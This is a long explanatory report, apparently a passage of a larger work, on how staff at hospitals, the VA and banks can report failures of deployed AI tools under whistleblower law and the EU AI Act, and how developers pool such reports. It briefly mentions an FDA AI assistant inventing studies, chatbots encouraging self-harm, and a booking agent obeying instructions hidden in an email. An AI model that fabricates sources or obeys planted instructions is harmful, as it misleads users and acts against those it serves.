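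The Merit Systems Protection Board dismissed his appeal for lack of jurisdiction. The Federal Circuit reversed that decision on 22 September 2026 in *Oguntade v. MSPB* (No. 2025-1114), finding his disclosures "detailed and facially well-supported". The VA handles over 1.5 million claims a year, and the court accepted that using the unmodified tool on live claims was plausibly a serious enough error to count as gross mismanagement. The opposing party was the Board, not the VA, despite Santiago's headline.

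The court ruled only on jurisdiction, so it did not decide whether the VA punished Oguntade for his reports, or even whether there was gross mismanagement. Oguntade, who lost his job more than five years ago, can now try to prove both, and the VA can try to prove that it would have ended his contract anyway.

Complaints about such tools have continued. In July 2026, Representative Nikki Budzinski said that some VA employees had reported getting incorrect information from claims-processing technology (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*).

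### Why "gross mismanagement" matters

Oguntade's report would have been hard to fit into most other categories, because a tool that adds five days to a claim does not obviously break a law or endanger anyone's health. Gross mismanagement covers a decision that creates a substantial risk of serious harm to an agency's ability to do its job. It does not cover ordinary mistakes or choices that reasonable people could disagree about.

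The stronger allegation against the VA is that it put the same model back into use after an analyst had shown managers that it was not working. Buying a tool that turns out to be poor would normally be an ordinary mistake. A federal employee with a similar concern can strengthen a report by recording how many people the tool affects, what managers already knew and when they decided to keep using it.

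Employees of private companies have no general equivalent. Suppose an analyst at a private insurer finds that a similar tool delays sick customers' claims by five days, and the insurer dismisses her for reporting it. She would need to show that the delay broke a rule, such as a state deadline for paying claims. If every payment arrived within the deadline, she might have no protection.

Two federal laws give similar protection to some private staff. One protects employees of federal contractors and grant recipients who report gross mismanagement of the contract or grant, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It could protect an engineer at a company that runs an AI tool for the VA. The other protects bank employees who report gross mismanagement at their own bank, but only if they report it to a federal banking regulator or the attorney general. A loan officer who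 tells only her manager that a credit model is failing would have to rely on another law.

### Which workers the AI laws cover

The new state laws on AI do little for staff at deployers. California's Senate Bill 53 protects employees of companies that train frontier models. It does not protect staff at organisations that only use those models, such as nurses at a hospital, whatever problems they find. Most of its protection is for staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to Gantt, a Harvard law student who analysed the law for the labour law blog OnLabor. It leaves out contractors, outside auditors and employees in other jobs. Reports by covered staff must concern a breach of the Act or a danger from what it defines as a catastrophic risk.

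New York's RAISE Act also regulates developers of frontier models but has no whistleblower protection. Workers there have to use the state's general whistleblower law, which may suit the nurse better anyway because it covers danger and is not limited to AI companies.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792) could reach much further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and two members of the House of Representatives introduced a matching bill. The proposal will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

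According to Luskin, the bill's definition of an "AI violation" includes any breach of federal law during the development, deployment or use of AI, and any failure to respond adequately to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. "Deployment" and "use" describe what hospitals, banks and recruiters do with AI. Gantt reads the bill as covering employees and independent contractors at any kind of employer, not only AI companies.

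For the nurse, the words about an inadequate response matter most. When she reports the first false allergy, the hospital has not yet had a chance to respond, so she may not be covered. Once a manager has told her to correct the notes by hand and drop the matter, her next report fits the definition much better. She would still have to show that the danger was substantial and specific, and four errors that a nurse caught might not be enough. A list of affected patients or a random check of notes would strengthen her case.

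The bill would protect reports to supervisors, internal compliance staff, federal regulators, law enforcement and Congress. A report to a state health department or to the vendor might not be covered. A worker whose employer retaliates could complain to the Labor Department and later go to federal court, which could order the employer to reinstate the worker and pay double the lost wages. No employment contract or forced arbitration clause could remove these rights.

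### The case for a broader law

The main argument for such a law is that legislation lags behind technology. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) compares AI with online file sharing. Napster, a service for exchanging music, started in 1999, and in 2005 courts were still deciding whether its successors were legal. An employee who sees a danger from AI cannot wait six years to learn whether it was against the law. Federal employees and railway workers can already report some dangers without identifying a broken rule.

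Bullock and Arnold also think the bill would place little burden on companies, because it would not require them to test anything or delay a product. It would only bar them from punishing people who report lawfully. Their examples come from companies that build AI, but the case for protection is at least as strong at organisations that deploy it. Few American laws say how accurate a clinical note-taking tool must be, for example, so a hospital could ignore a serious fault without clearly breaking the law.

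Companies might object that staff could use a broad law to take trade secrets to a competitor. Wilson and colleagues reply that people can usually describe a danger without revealing a secret, and that those who need to reveal one can tell a regulator in private. They also found few examples of whistleblowers exposing trade secrets. The bill protects reports to the employer and to government, but not to the press, which answers most of this objection. However, a nurse whose employer and regulator both ignored her would have no protection under the bill if she went to a newspaper.

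Weak claims are a more serious problem. Almost every AI tool makes mistakes, and an employee who dislikes a tool, or who expects to be dismissed for poor work, could call any of those mistakes a danger. Employers might then hesitate to try new tools or to dismiss people for good reasons. In a concurring opinion in *Oguntade*, one judge cautioned that the ruling should not discourage experiments to reduce the VA's backlog of claims. But the judge also wrote that the VA "appears to have been unresponsive to reasonable attempts" to raise concerns.

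The requirement of a "substantial and specific" danger would exclude many weak claims. Bullock and Arnold accept that it would probably exclude speculative fears about future harm. It could also exclude early reports that deserve protection, because a nurse who has seen one false allergy cannot know whether there are hundreds. A law could protect any honest internal report of a possible danger, since an employer loses little by hearing about a danger that turns out to be minor, and keep the higher standard for reports to outsiders.

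Luskin would widen the bill to cover reports that an employer has broken its own safety rules. This would help staff at deployers, since a hospital's policy on when to pause an AI tool is often more specific than any statute. But it could also encourage employers to write vaguer policies, or none, so that they have fewer rules to break. Limiting the protection to rules that the employer has published, or that a regulator requires it to have, would reduce that risk.

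Another objection is that existing laws already provide much of this protection. That is fairly convincing for a nurse at the VA or at a hospital in California, New York or Illinois, but much less so for one in a state where she must rely on the public policy exception. LawAI argues that even workers who already have protection would be more likely to speak up if one clear law set it out. A federal law could set a minimum and leave stronger state laws in place.

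A new right would also need faster enforcement. The Labor Department already handles retaliation complaints from aviation workers, and Wilson and colleagues report that it took nearly four years to investigate one from John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower. They recommend letting workers take a case to federal court if the department has not decided it within 180 days, though that is still a long time for a nurse to go without a salary.

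## Getting a report to the developer, a regulator or the public

Someone still has to tell the vendor about the false allergies, because the nurse's legal protection doesn't fix the note-taking tool. This is normally the hospital's job, but the hospital has several reasons not to do it.

### Why deployers keep failures to themselves

One reason is liability. A written warning that a tool lists allergies patients don't have is evidence that the hospital knew about the danger, and a patient's lawyer may later ask for it. A bank that admits its loan model was unfair may face claims from everyone the model rejected. Both also want to avoid bad publicity.

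Managers who have spent money on a tool and praised it in public find it hard to report that it does not work. The VA resumed using the model in its claims tool after an analyst told managers that the claimed gains were not real.

Some deployers also depend on the vendor. A hospital that gets its whole records system from one company cannot easily leave, and it may worry about slower support or a higher price at the next renewal.

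Even a hospital with none of these worries gains little from reporting, because most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose documenting the false allergies costs it £15,000 in staff time, and a fix would save each of the vendor's 200 hospitals £10,000. The fix is worth £2 million in total, but the reporting hospital is £5,000 worse off.

The hospital does have reasons to warn the vendor privately. It cannot repair the product itself, and its contract may promise compensation only if it reports faults promptly. If a patient is harmed, having warned the vendor also looks much better than having kept quiet. But none of these is a reason to tell a regulator or the other 199 hospitals.

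### Contract terms that restrict criticism

A contract can also limit what the customer may say. If it treats screenshots, documents and performance figures as the vendor's confidential information, a hospital may hesitate to show another hospital what went wrong.

In 2015 the news organisation Politico obtained 11 contracts between US health systems and six large vendors of electronic health records. All but one had a clause that could keep a wide range of information about the product from the public. Critics called these "gag clauses".

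Congress responded in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The rule that carries it out, eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications*, bars developers of health-record software from restricting what people say on six subjects. They include how usable and secure the software is, what users experienced and how they used it. How much protection a statement gets depends on who receives it:

- **A government agency, an accreditor or a Patient Safety Organization:** The vendor may not restrict reports of adverse events, hazards or unsafe conditions at all, even if they contain confidential information.
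- **Anyone else, such as another hospital or a newspaper:** The vendor may protect its intellectual property and the parts of the product that users do not see. It may also insist that people share only the relevant screenshots and do not alter them, except to resize or annotate them.

A screenshot of an invented patient in a test system meets that last condition without exposing a real patient's data.

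The rule lets a vendor restrict its own employees, except that a hospital that develops its own certified software may not restrict staff who use it. Vendors may not sign, renew or enforce a contract that breaks the rule. The health-records company ModMed tells customers in its *Communication Condition of Certification Notice* that it cannot prohibit such communications unless the rule permits it. A fact sheet from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC, 2022), the federal office that certifies this software, invites users to report vendors that try to prohibit them.

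The communications rule was in force in August 2026. ONC has since completed a deregulation package, the *HTI-5 Final Rule*, which removes or revises many certification requirements. ONC's overview of the package does not mention the communications rule. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the proposal for the package, proposed cutting back two other conditions, on real-world testing and on reporting how customers use the software. The communications rule has therefore probably survived, but a hospital relying on it should check the current text.

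The package may still leave hospitals with less to report. In *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification*, Drummond Group, a firm that certifies health software, considers the change to decision-support tools the most consequential of the proposed revisions. Developers must currently give customers detailed information about predictive tools, including those that use AI. Hospitals are free to discuss a model's faults, but they will find fewer if they know less about the model.

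The rule covers only certified health software, so a company that sells only a note-taking tool may fall outside it. It binds the vendor but not the hospital, which can still tell the nurse to keep quiet. Whether she can safely ignore that instruction depends on whistleblowing law.

Banks and recruiters have to negotiate this freedom for themselves. They could ask for a clause such as "Nothing in this agreement prevents the customer or its staff from reporting errors, hazards or suspected breaches of law to a regulator, a safety organisation or other customers." Vendors are most likely to object to reports going to other customers. A reasonable compromise would let the vendor see such a report five working days in advance, but not block it.

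### The EU duty to pass failures on

EU law will override some of these incentives for high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest. The fifth paragraph of the EU AI Act's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) sets out what a deployer must do, depending on what it knows. A market surveillance authority is the national body that checks whether products on the market follow the rules.

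| What the deployer knows | Whom it must tell | How fast | Must it stop using the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something from routine monitoring that is relevant to the provider | The provider | No deadline | No |
| It has reason to think the system may present a risk, even when staff follow the instructions | The provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority | Without undue delay | Yes |
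| A serious incident has happened | The provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately | Yes, if it also has reason to think the system presents a risk |

The middle row matters most for near misses, because it applies before anyone is hurt. "Risk" here means a danger to health, safety or fundamental rights that goes beyond what is acceptable for the system's purpose, so an occasional small error does not count. For example, an AI system that ranks emergency patients by urgency is high-risk under the Act. Suppose a nurse sees it repeatedly give women with chest pain a low rank, and each time moves them up the queue herself. No serious incident has occurred, but the hospital now has reason to think the system is dangerous, so it must tell the vendor and the authority and stop using the system.

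That last duty may lead a manager to avoid deciding whether there is a risk, because he loses the tool the same day if he accepts that there is one. The nurse can write, if she believes it, that "continued use according to the instructions may endanger patients". This makes it harder for the hospital to claim later that it had no reason to think so.

The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer counts as unable to reach it and takes on the provider's reporting duties. A hospital that emails a provider on Friday and gets no answer could therefore be responsible for the whole report by Saturday. The draft does not settle whether an automatic receipt counts as an answer.

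The provider's deadlines, which the deployer would inherit, run from the moment it becomes aware of the incident:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several member states
- 10 days if someone has died
- 15 days for other serious incidents

The provider may submit an incomplete first report if a full one would be late. It must also investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider could break this rule by replacing the model overnight and then reporting that it could not reproduce the fault. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

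The 24-hour limits could still change. The European Commission's page on the draft guidance gives 7 November 2025 as the end of the consultation. Latvijas Banka's list, *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, is recent enough to include the AI Act's postponed dates and still describes the guidance as a draft.

The duty does not require police forces to share sensitive operational data. A bank meets the duty to monitor by following the governance rules in financial law, but this rule covers only monitoring, so a bank would apparently still have to report serious incidents. A deployer that breaks Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower).

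### A similar duty in American hospitals

American hospitals have had a comparable duty since the early 1990s. Under 21 CFR Part 803, a hospital must report within ten working days of learning that a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It reports deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it does not know who made the device. The ten days start when a member of the hospital's medical staff, such as a nurse, learns of the event.

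Software that looks for bleeding on brain scans is a medical device, but a tool that only drafts notes generally is not. Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. Manufacturers must report a malfunction that could cause death or serious injury if it happened again, but they may learn of it only if a hospital chooses to tell them.

Hospitals have followed this duty poorly. Congress created it after its auditors found in 1986 that hospitals reported fewer than 1% of device problems to the FDA, and were less likely to report the more serious ones. The FDA began inspecting 17 hospitals in December 2015. It found that some had not reported deaths or serious injuries, and that staff often did not know the rules. A Senate investigation published in January 2016 looked at infections spread by duodenoscopes, flexible tubes that doctors pass into the small intestine. It found no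 sign that any of the American hospitals with outbreaks had sent the manufacturer the required form.

None of these findings gives a current rate of compliance. The 1986 figure predates the duty and includes minor problems, and the FDA did not choose its 17 hospitals at random. But the findings suggest that fear of lawsuits is only part of the problem. American law keeps a hospital's device report out of private lawsuits unless the person who made the report knew it was false, and many hospitals still did not report. A hospital can fail to meet the duty for years if its staff do not know about it and nobody checks.

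European hospitals may do the same with Article 26, which has no such protection from lawsuits. A regulator could look for organisations that haven't reported, as well as for bad reports. If 50 hospitals use the same triage tool and 12 of them have reported a fault, the regulator should phone the other 38.

### Routes that bypass the employer

If her employer does not pass the report on, an insider can take it to the developer, a regulator or the public herself. Her choice depends on who can act on it and how much she would risk.

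| Who receives the report | What they can do | Main risk to the insider |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's or model developer's support staff | Find the cause and fix it for every customer | They may tell her employer, and the law may not protect the report |
| A developer's bounty programme | Pay for certain flaws and fix them | She may break its terms, or her employer's rules on testing |
| A sector regulator | Demand records, order changes, impose fines | Retaliation, though this is usually the best-protected outside route |
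| An inspector general | Obtain an agency's records and publish findings | Colleagues may guess who complained |
| A legislator | Question officials in public, request an audit, change the law | Protection varies, and details may become public |
| A union | Raise a shared problem without naming anyone | The employer may not recognise the union |
| An incident database | Publish a record that others can search | Details in the entry may identify her |
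| An anonymous tip line | Advise her or pass the information on | The law may not treat it as a protected recipient |
| A journalist | Make the failure public | Legal protection is weakest here |

Reporting a failure to the vendor is the quickest way to get it fixed, and the vendor's support desk can look up the case by time and reference number. The model's developer is harder to reach and may ask on its form for the conversation with the model. A nurse using the vendor's product never sees that conversation, because the product writes the instructions to the model.

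A bounty programme pays outsiders for finding flaws, but usually only security flaws or ways around a model's safeguards. When OpenAI started its programme in 2023, it excluded problems with the content of the model's answers unless they also affected security, so a report of a false allergy would have earned nothing. Someone who finds that a booking agent obeys instructions hidden in a patient's email has a stronger claim to payment, but should get permission before testing the flaw on the hospital's system.

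**Regulators.** A sector regulator has the strongest powers over both the deployer and the vendor. In the United States, a nurse can report a device problem to the FDA through its voluntary MedWatch programme without waiting for her hospital. The main difficulty is finding a regulator that covers the tool. The FDA may have no power over a note-taking tool, but a health department can inspect the hospital that uses it.

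**Incident databases.** The AI Incident Database relies on public sources, so it is of little use to someone who has only an internal record. After a court case or news story makes the failure public, an entry can help other deployers recognise the same failure.

Services such as the AI Anonymous Tipline may suit someone who does not know where to go or fears being identified. Before sending anything, she should find out who runs the service, who reads the tips, whether a lawyer is involved and what happens next. Whistleblowing laws usually protect reports to particular recipients, and a private tip line may not be one of them. Speaking to her own lawyer first is safer because that conversation is normally confidential.

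### How complaints about VA claims software became public

In 2026, problems with automation at the VA's benefits service became known through three of these routes, and each route provided a different kind of evidence. The problems did not all involve the same tool.

The best figures come from the VA's inspector general (VA OIG), whose *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (30 April 2026) examined decisions on claims from the families of veterans who died because of their service. The software applied fixed rules, so this was automation but not necessarily AI. According to VA OIG, at least 8,000 decisions or letters left out findings in the family's favour and had other faults, such as incomplete summaries of the evidence. At least 2% of decisions contained legal errors, which led to an estimated $2.7 million in improper payments. The VA also checked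 automated claims less rigorously than others.

No claims examiner could have counted those 8,000 cases from her own desk. The inspectors also showed their method to the VA's head of quality sampling, and the VA's quality staff agreed with them about the errors they found. This made the facts hard for the VA to dispute. It objected only to any implication that automated and manual claims need identical checklists, which the inspectors said they had not suggested.

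An inspector general is slow, though. In a case that did not involve AI, someone told the hotline in July 2024 that a manager in Philadelphia was letting an employee "blindly" approve hundreds of disability decisions a day. VA OIG published its findings 14 months later in *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025). An inspector general can recommend changes but cannot order an agency to make them.

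*Barrett, VA Officials Discuss IT Modernization And Claim Processing* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Tom Barrett, describes a House subcommittee hearing he chaired on 13 July 2026 about the system the VA uses to manage claims. Robles reported that Nikki Budzinski, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, relayed complaints from VA employees. According to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*, she said that the VA's automation and AI tools "often produce incorrect information, compounding issues and slowing production". Some examiners felt more like an "unpaid software tester" than a claims examiner. She also said that the VA punishes staff who miss production targets, which gives them a reason to work around a bad output rather than report it.

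Budzinski put these complaints on the public record without naming anyone who made them. But officials tend to answer general complaints in general terms. According to FedScoop, Robert Orifici, a senior VA technology official, told the hearing that trained staff decide every disability claim and that the software only supports them. The inspector general had found in April that software processed some survivors' claims from start to finish, and that the VA had not fully explained this to Congress. Both statements can be true, because a survivor's claim is not a disability claim, but someone who heard only Orifici could have thought that staff decided every survivor's claim too. An employee who briefs a legislator should therefore supply the type of claim, the name of the tool and a question that officials cannot answer in general terms, such as how many claims no one read.

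The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, also took part in the hearing. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2026) listed older weaknesses, including gaps in how the VA manages training for claims processors. According to FedScoop, GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, told the subcommittee that rapid deployment without a focus on governance had already caused unintended consequences. His testimony gave the employees' complaints some independent support, but it included no test of the tools they had complained about.

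Some VA employees went to the press. Four months after the hearing, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reported employees' accounts that an automated tool for speeding up claims makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. In August, *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) had pointed to a different cause, the pressure on staff to decide claims quickly. The two explanations are compatible, because an examiner in a hurry is less likely to catch the software's mistakes. A rise in errors therefore does not show how many the software caused. To find out, the VA would have to compare automated and manual claims of similar difficulty.

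Journalists can act faster than an inspector general and do not need an agency's permission to publish. FDA staff also went to the press when their AI assistant made up studies. But reporters cannot order the VA to hand over its logs, and employees have less legal protection when they talk to a reporter than when they call the hotline.

A union might have collected these complaints much earlier. If 30 examiners tell a union representative about the same wrong output, she can take it to managers as one problem and leave out their names. The VA has weakened that route by ending its union agreements. Katz reported that the decision was still in litigation.

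### A worked choice: a loan model and a protected group

Suppose an analyst at a private bank in an EU country notices in December 2026 that the loan model the bank bought from a vendor uses applicants' postcodes. As part of her job, she takes a random sample of 400 recent applicants from districts where most people belong to an ethnic minority. She compares them with 400 applicants from other districts who have similar incomes, debts and repayment histories.

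The model approved 48% of applicants from the minority districts and 62% of the others. If the true approval rates were equal, a gap of 14 percentage points or more would turn up by chance in fewer than one comparison in 10,000. The gap almost certainly has another cause, which could be the postcode or a difference that she did not match for, such as job security.

**Inside the bank.** She should start with the bank's whistleblowing channel and copy in the compliance team, because they can stop the harm fastest. Her report should give totals and the model's version but no customers' names. She can ask the bank to keep the data, to have a person review recent rejections, and to send her findings to the vendor.

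Her report is probably protected, because the Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of consumer protection law, and new EU consumer credit rules ban discrimination in granting loans. Member states had to apply those rules from 20 November 2026, but she should still check her country's law, since some countries are late in making such changes.

She should let the bank contact the vendor. If she writes to the vendor herself, she gives the bank's confidential data to a company that has its own reasons to keep the matter quiet, and the Directive may not protect her for doing so.

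**The regulator.** The bank has up to three months after its acknowledgement to give her feedback, but she does not have to wait that long. If 100 people from these districts apply each week, a 14-point gap means about 14 miss out on a loan each week, or about 180 over three months. She could give the bank two weeks to stop using the postcode or to review the rejections by hand. If it does neither, she should go to the authority her country has designated for such reports, probably the financial supervisor. Unlike her, the authority can demand the bank's data and the model's documents.

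The bank may reply that postcodes help to predict who will repay. This could be a defence, because EU law allows some rules with unequal effects if they serve a legitimate aim and are proportionate. She can ask the bank to test the model with and without postcodes. If the model predicts repayment almost as well without them, the bank will find it hard to justify keeping them.

**The public.** She should go to a journalist only if the authority fails to act in time or one of the Directive's other conditions for public disclosure is met. She can wait to report to an incident database until the facts are public. An inspector general is not an option because a private bank doesn't have one. A legislator would be more useful if several banks used the same model.

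From December 2027 the bank itself may have to report such a case. The European Commission's draft gives almost the same example, a model that uses postcodes and systematically rejects applicants from mainly minority neighbourhoods. But the draft limits reports about fundamental rights to serious breaches "on a large scale", and a small bank could argue that its own rejections do not qualify. The vendor may have sold the same model to 40 other banks, so the analyst should ask in the report which other lenders use it.

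An analyst in the United Kingdom could take the same evidence to the Financial Conduct Authority. An analyst in the United States should first check the current lending rules. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to stop treating unequal effects alone as discrimination under its main lending rule. If that change applies, the figures for the two groups may not be enough. She would then need evidence that the bank treated applicants differently because of their ethnicity, such as an email recommending postcodes as a substitute for ethnicity.

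## How developers and regulators can use the reports

A hospital's report about false allergies usually reaches the vendor as one support ticket among hundreds. The vendor has to decide whether the report shows a fault in the product, and the answer often depends on what other customers have seen.

### From a report to a fix

Suppose the hospital passes on the nurse's report of the false penicillin allergy. A vendor that handles it well goes through seven steps:

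1. Triage: someone judges how much harm the error could do if nobody caught it, and how many customers may have the same problem. A false allergy is urgent even though this patient came to no harm.
2. Reproduction: engineers run the same case, without the patient's identity, on the same version of the product.
3. Matching: they search for other reports of allergies that nobody had mentioned, whatever cause each reporter suspected.
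4. Finding the cause: they change one part of the system at a time until the error disappears.
5. A fix or a warning: the vendor undoes an update, rewrites its instructions to the model, or stops the tool from adding allergies. If a fix will take weeks, it warns users now.
6. Notice to other deployers: every customer on the affected versions learns what went wrong and how to find false allergies already in its records.
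7. An answer to the reporter: the hospital, and through it the nurse, learns what the vendor found and changed.

Rare failures are hard to reproduce. If the tool makes this error once in 5,000 notes, engineers would need about 15,000 ordinary runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. With the original recording and settings, they might see it within a few runs, because something in that case may have triggered it.

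A vendor can easily forget to notify other deployers once it has repaired the software. But the repair does not remove the false allergies that the old version left in other hospitals' records.

If the model is at fault, the vendor has to pass the report on to the model's developer. Three vendors may each have one odd report about the same model, and only the developer could discover that the reports match. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that AI agents widen existing information gaps between model developers, the companies that build systems on their models, and deployers.

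A regulator can compare vendors. If false allergies turn up in four vendors' tools, the regulator could change the rules for all of them, for example by requiring each tool to show the sentence or record an allergy came from.

### Pooling reports from many deployers

Suppose a failure occurs once in 5,000 uses, and 50 deployers each use the tool 2,000 times a month. Each deployer should expect 0.4 cases a month. The number it actually sees follows a Poisson distribution, which describes rare, independent events:

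P(2 or more) = 1 − e^(−0.4) × (1 + 0.4) ≈ 6%

In any month, about 33 of the 50 deployers see no cases, and about three see two or more. Even those three may attribute their cases to bad luck. Together, the 50 deployers have about 20 cases a month, which is enough to reveal a pattern if somebody collects them.

How soon the developer notices depends on how many of those cases people report.

| | 5% of cases reported | 50% of cases reported |
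|---|---|---|
| Reports the developer receives | 1 a month | 10 a month |
| Chance of a month with no reports | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| Average wait for a third report | 3 months | 9 days |
| Failures by then, reported or not | 60 | 6 |

The share of failures that customers report also affects whether the developer can tell that a fix worked. Suppose the developer releases a fix and then receives no reports for a month. If customers report only 5% of failures, there is a 37% chance of this happening even if the fix did nothing. The chance falls to 5% only after three months without reports.

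Real failures are often less evenly spread. If the error depends on how a hospital stores old allergy records, most of the 20 cases may come from two or three hospitals, which would notice the problem sooner. Pooling reports still helps, because engineers can look for what those hospitals have in common.

### Why raw counts mislead

The number of reports can rise while a product gets safer. Suppose a vendor receives 10 reports about 100,000 notes in one month and 20 reports about 300,000 notes a few months later. Reports have doubled, but reports per note have fallen by a third.

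Publicity also raises the count. After a news story about false allergies, nurses may report errors they would previously have just deleted. One event can also produce several reports if the nurse, her manager and the IT department each send one. The vendor should merge these, but not reports of similar errors in different patients' notes, because repeated errors are the pattern it is looking for. The patient's case number and the time of the note identify duplicates better than similar wording does.

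The classification framework by Mengesha and colleagues accounts for growth in use by estimating harm separately from exposure, the number of opportunities for the harm to occur. The analyst starts with a precise question stating who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. For the note-taking tool, the question might be "Among patients whose notes the tool drafted, how many had a false allergy added to their record each month?" The analyst then compares two periods and puts the result into one of four categories, or calls it unclassifiable if the data are too weak.

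| Category | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Investigate urgently and consider new rules |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Keep watching, since safeguards seem to be working |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protect the smaller group still at risk |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Keep the current measures |

Mengesha and colleagues tried this on chatbots that encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when American users seek support. The OECD's collection of news reports on AI incidents had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

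News reports capture very few such conversations, so the totals were also estimated from company figures and surveys. Harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, a factor of 1.7. Conversations in which users sought this kind of support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, a factor of 3. Harm per conversation therefore fell by over 40%, although more people were harmed in total. The framework classifies this as "mitigating" with a probability of 59%, compared with 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating".

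Mengesha and colleagues assumed that the same share of users had such conversations throughout, and that other chatbots responded as well as ChatGPT. The fall in harm per conversation therefore comes from OpenAI's own grading of its models' answers.

A vendor of a workplace tool is better placed to estimate exposure, because it can usually count uses. Harm is harder to estimate because people don't report every failure. Comparing reports from two periods avoids this problem only if people report the same share of failures in both, and a news story or a new reporting form can change that share. Repeated random checks of the tool's output would show whether the share had changed.

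### What reports on AI medical devices can show

MAUDE, the FDA's database of device reports, is a good test of what pooled reports can reveal because manufacturers and hospitals have had to report to it for decades. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined all 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They searched MAUDE and the websites of regulators in 18 European countries, which publish manufacturers' safety notices to users.

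Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices. A recall can mean correcting a device as well as removing it from use.

| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (16.7%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28.0%) |
| Both | 16 | 8 (50.0%) |

Only 52 of the 903 devices had any report in MAUDE. About half of the recalled devices appeared in neither source, so a regulator that relied on these reports would have had no warning about them.

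Devices with reports were still much more likely to face a recall. This may be partly because popular devices attract more reports and give users more chances to find a fault. A European safety notice may also announce the same correction as the American recall, in which case it was not an early warning. The groups are also small, so the percentages are rough.

Manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reports of "usage" problems, where people had not used the device as its maker expected, and nine of the 18 with reports coded as "insufficient information". In Ren and colleagues' statistical model, each type of report was associated with roughly three times the risk of recall, though the margins of error just include no effect. A vendor that closes a ticket as "user error", or because it lacks detail, may be discarding a useful warning.

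These reports cannot show how often AI devices fail. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 adverse events: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. They involved 36 devices, 5.2% of those in the study. MAUDE does not record how many times hospitals used each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

Reports of near misses are also scarce, and hospitals do not have to file them. The review *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports in which 16% described actual harm and only 4% described near misses, though other reports in that set may describe faults that could have caused harm.

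Even finding the relevant reports is difficult. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes the search as "highly burdensome", because the standard naming systems for devices have no codes for AI and each regulator's database works differently. Automated text analysis was not accurate enough to replace reading the reports. Two careful studies can therefore count different numbers of events.

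The database can show that a type of failure exists and give investigators a place to start, but it is a poor basis for deciding which of two products is safer.

### What developers must monitor and report

Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, Article 72 of the EU AI Act will require developers to collect, document and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of the legal powers to halt AI systems, notes that this includes data "which may be provided by deployers". Mengesha and colleagues point out that the Act does not prescribe a method of analysis. Article 72 also does not require developers to answer deployers who send them reports.

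**Commitment 9 of the EU's code of practice** covers serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models. The code is voluntary and helps developers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the AI Act. According to act legal, developers send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and an update every four weeks until they have resolved the incident. They then send a final report within 60 days and keep the records for at least five years. They may report similar incidents together if they meet the deadline for the earliest one.

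Under the code, developers should listen to people outside the company. Its examples of monitoring methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and incident forms, and developers should help users and downstream companies report serious incidents. But deployers have no duty under the code to report, and no guarantee of a reply if they do.

**California's Senate Bill 53** requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the office. The office keeps the reports confidential and publishes an anonymised summary each year. New York's version of the law, which sets a 72-hour deadline, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Perez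 objects that neither law specifies what the office receiving a report should do with it, or ensures that the office has the expertise and power to intervene.

### Reports that fall below every threshold

The table assumes that the EU's high-risk rules already apply. It shows whether the developer would have to report each failure to an authority.

| What staff at a deployer report | EU AI Act, Article 73: high-risk systems | EU code, Commitment 9: most powerful general-purpose models | California, SB 53 |
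|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse deletes a false allergy before anyone acts on it | No | No | No |
| Nurses at 20 hospitals delete the same error in one month | No | No | No |
| A benefits tool adds five days to each decision | Probably not | Probably not | No |
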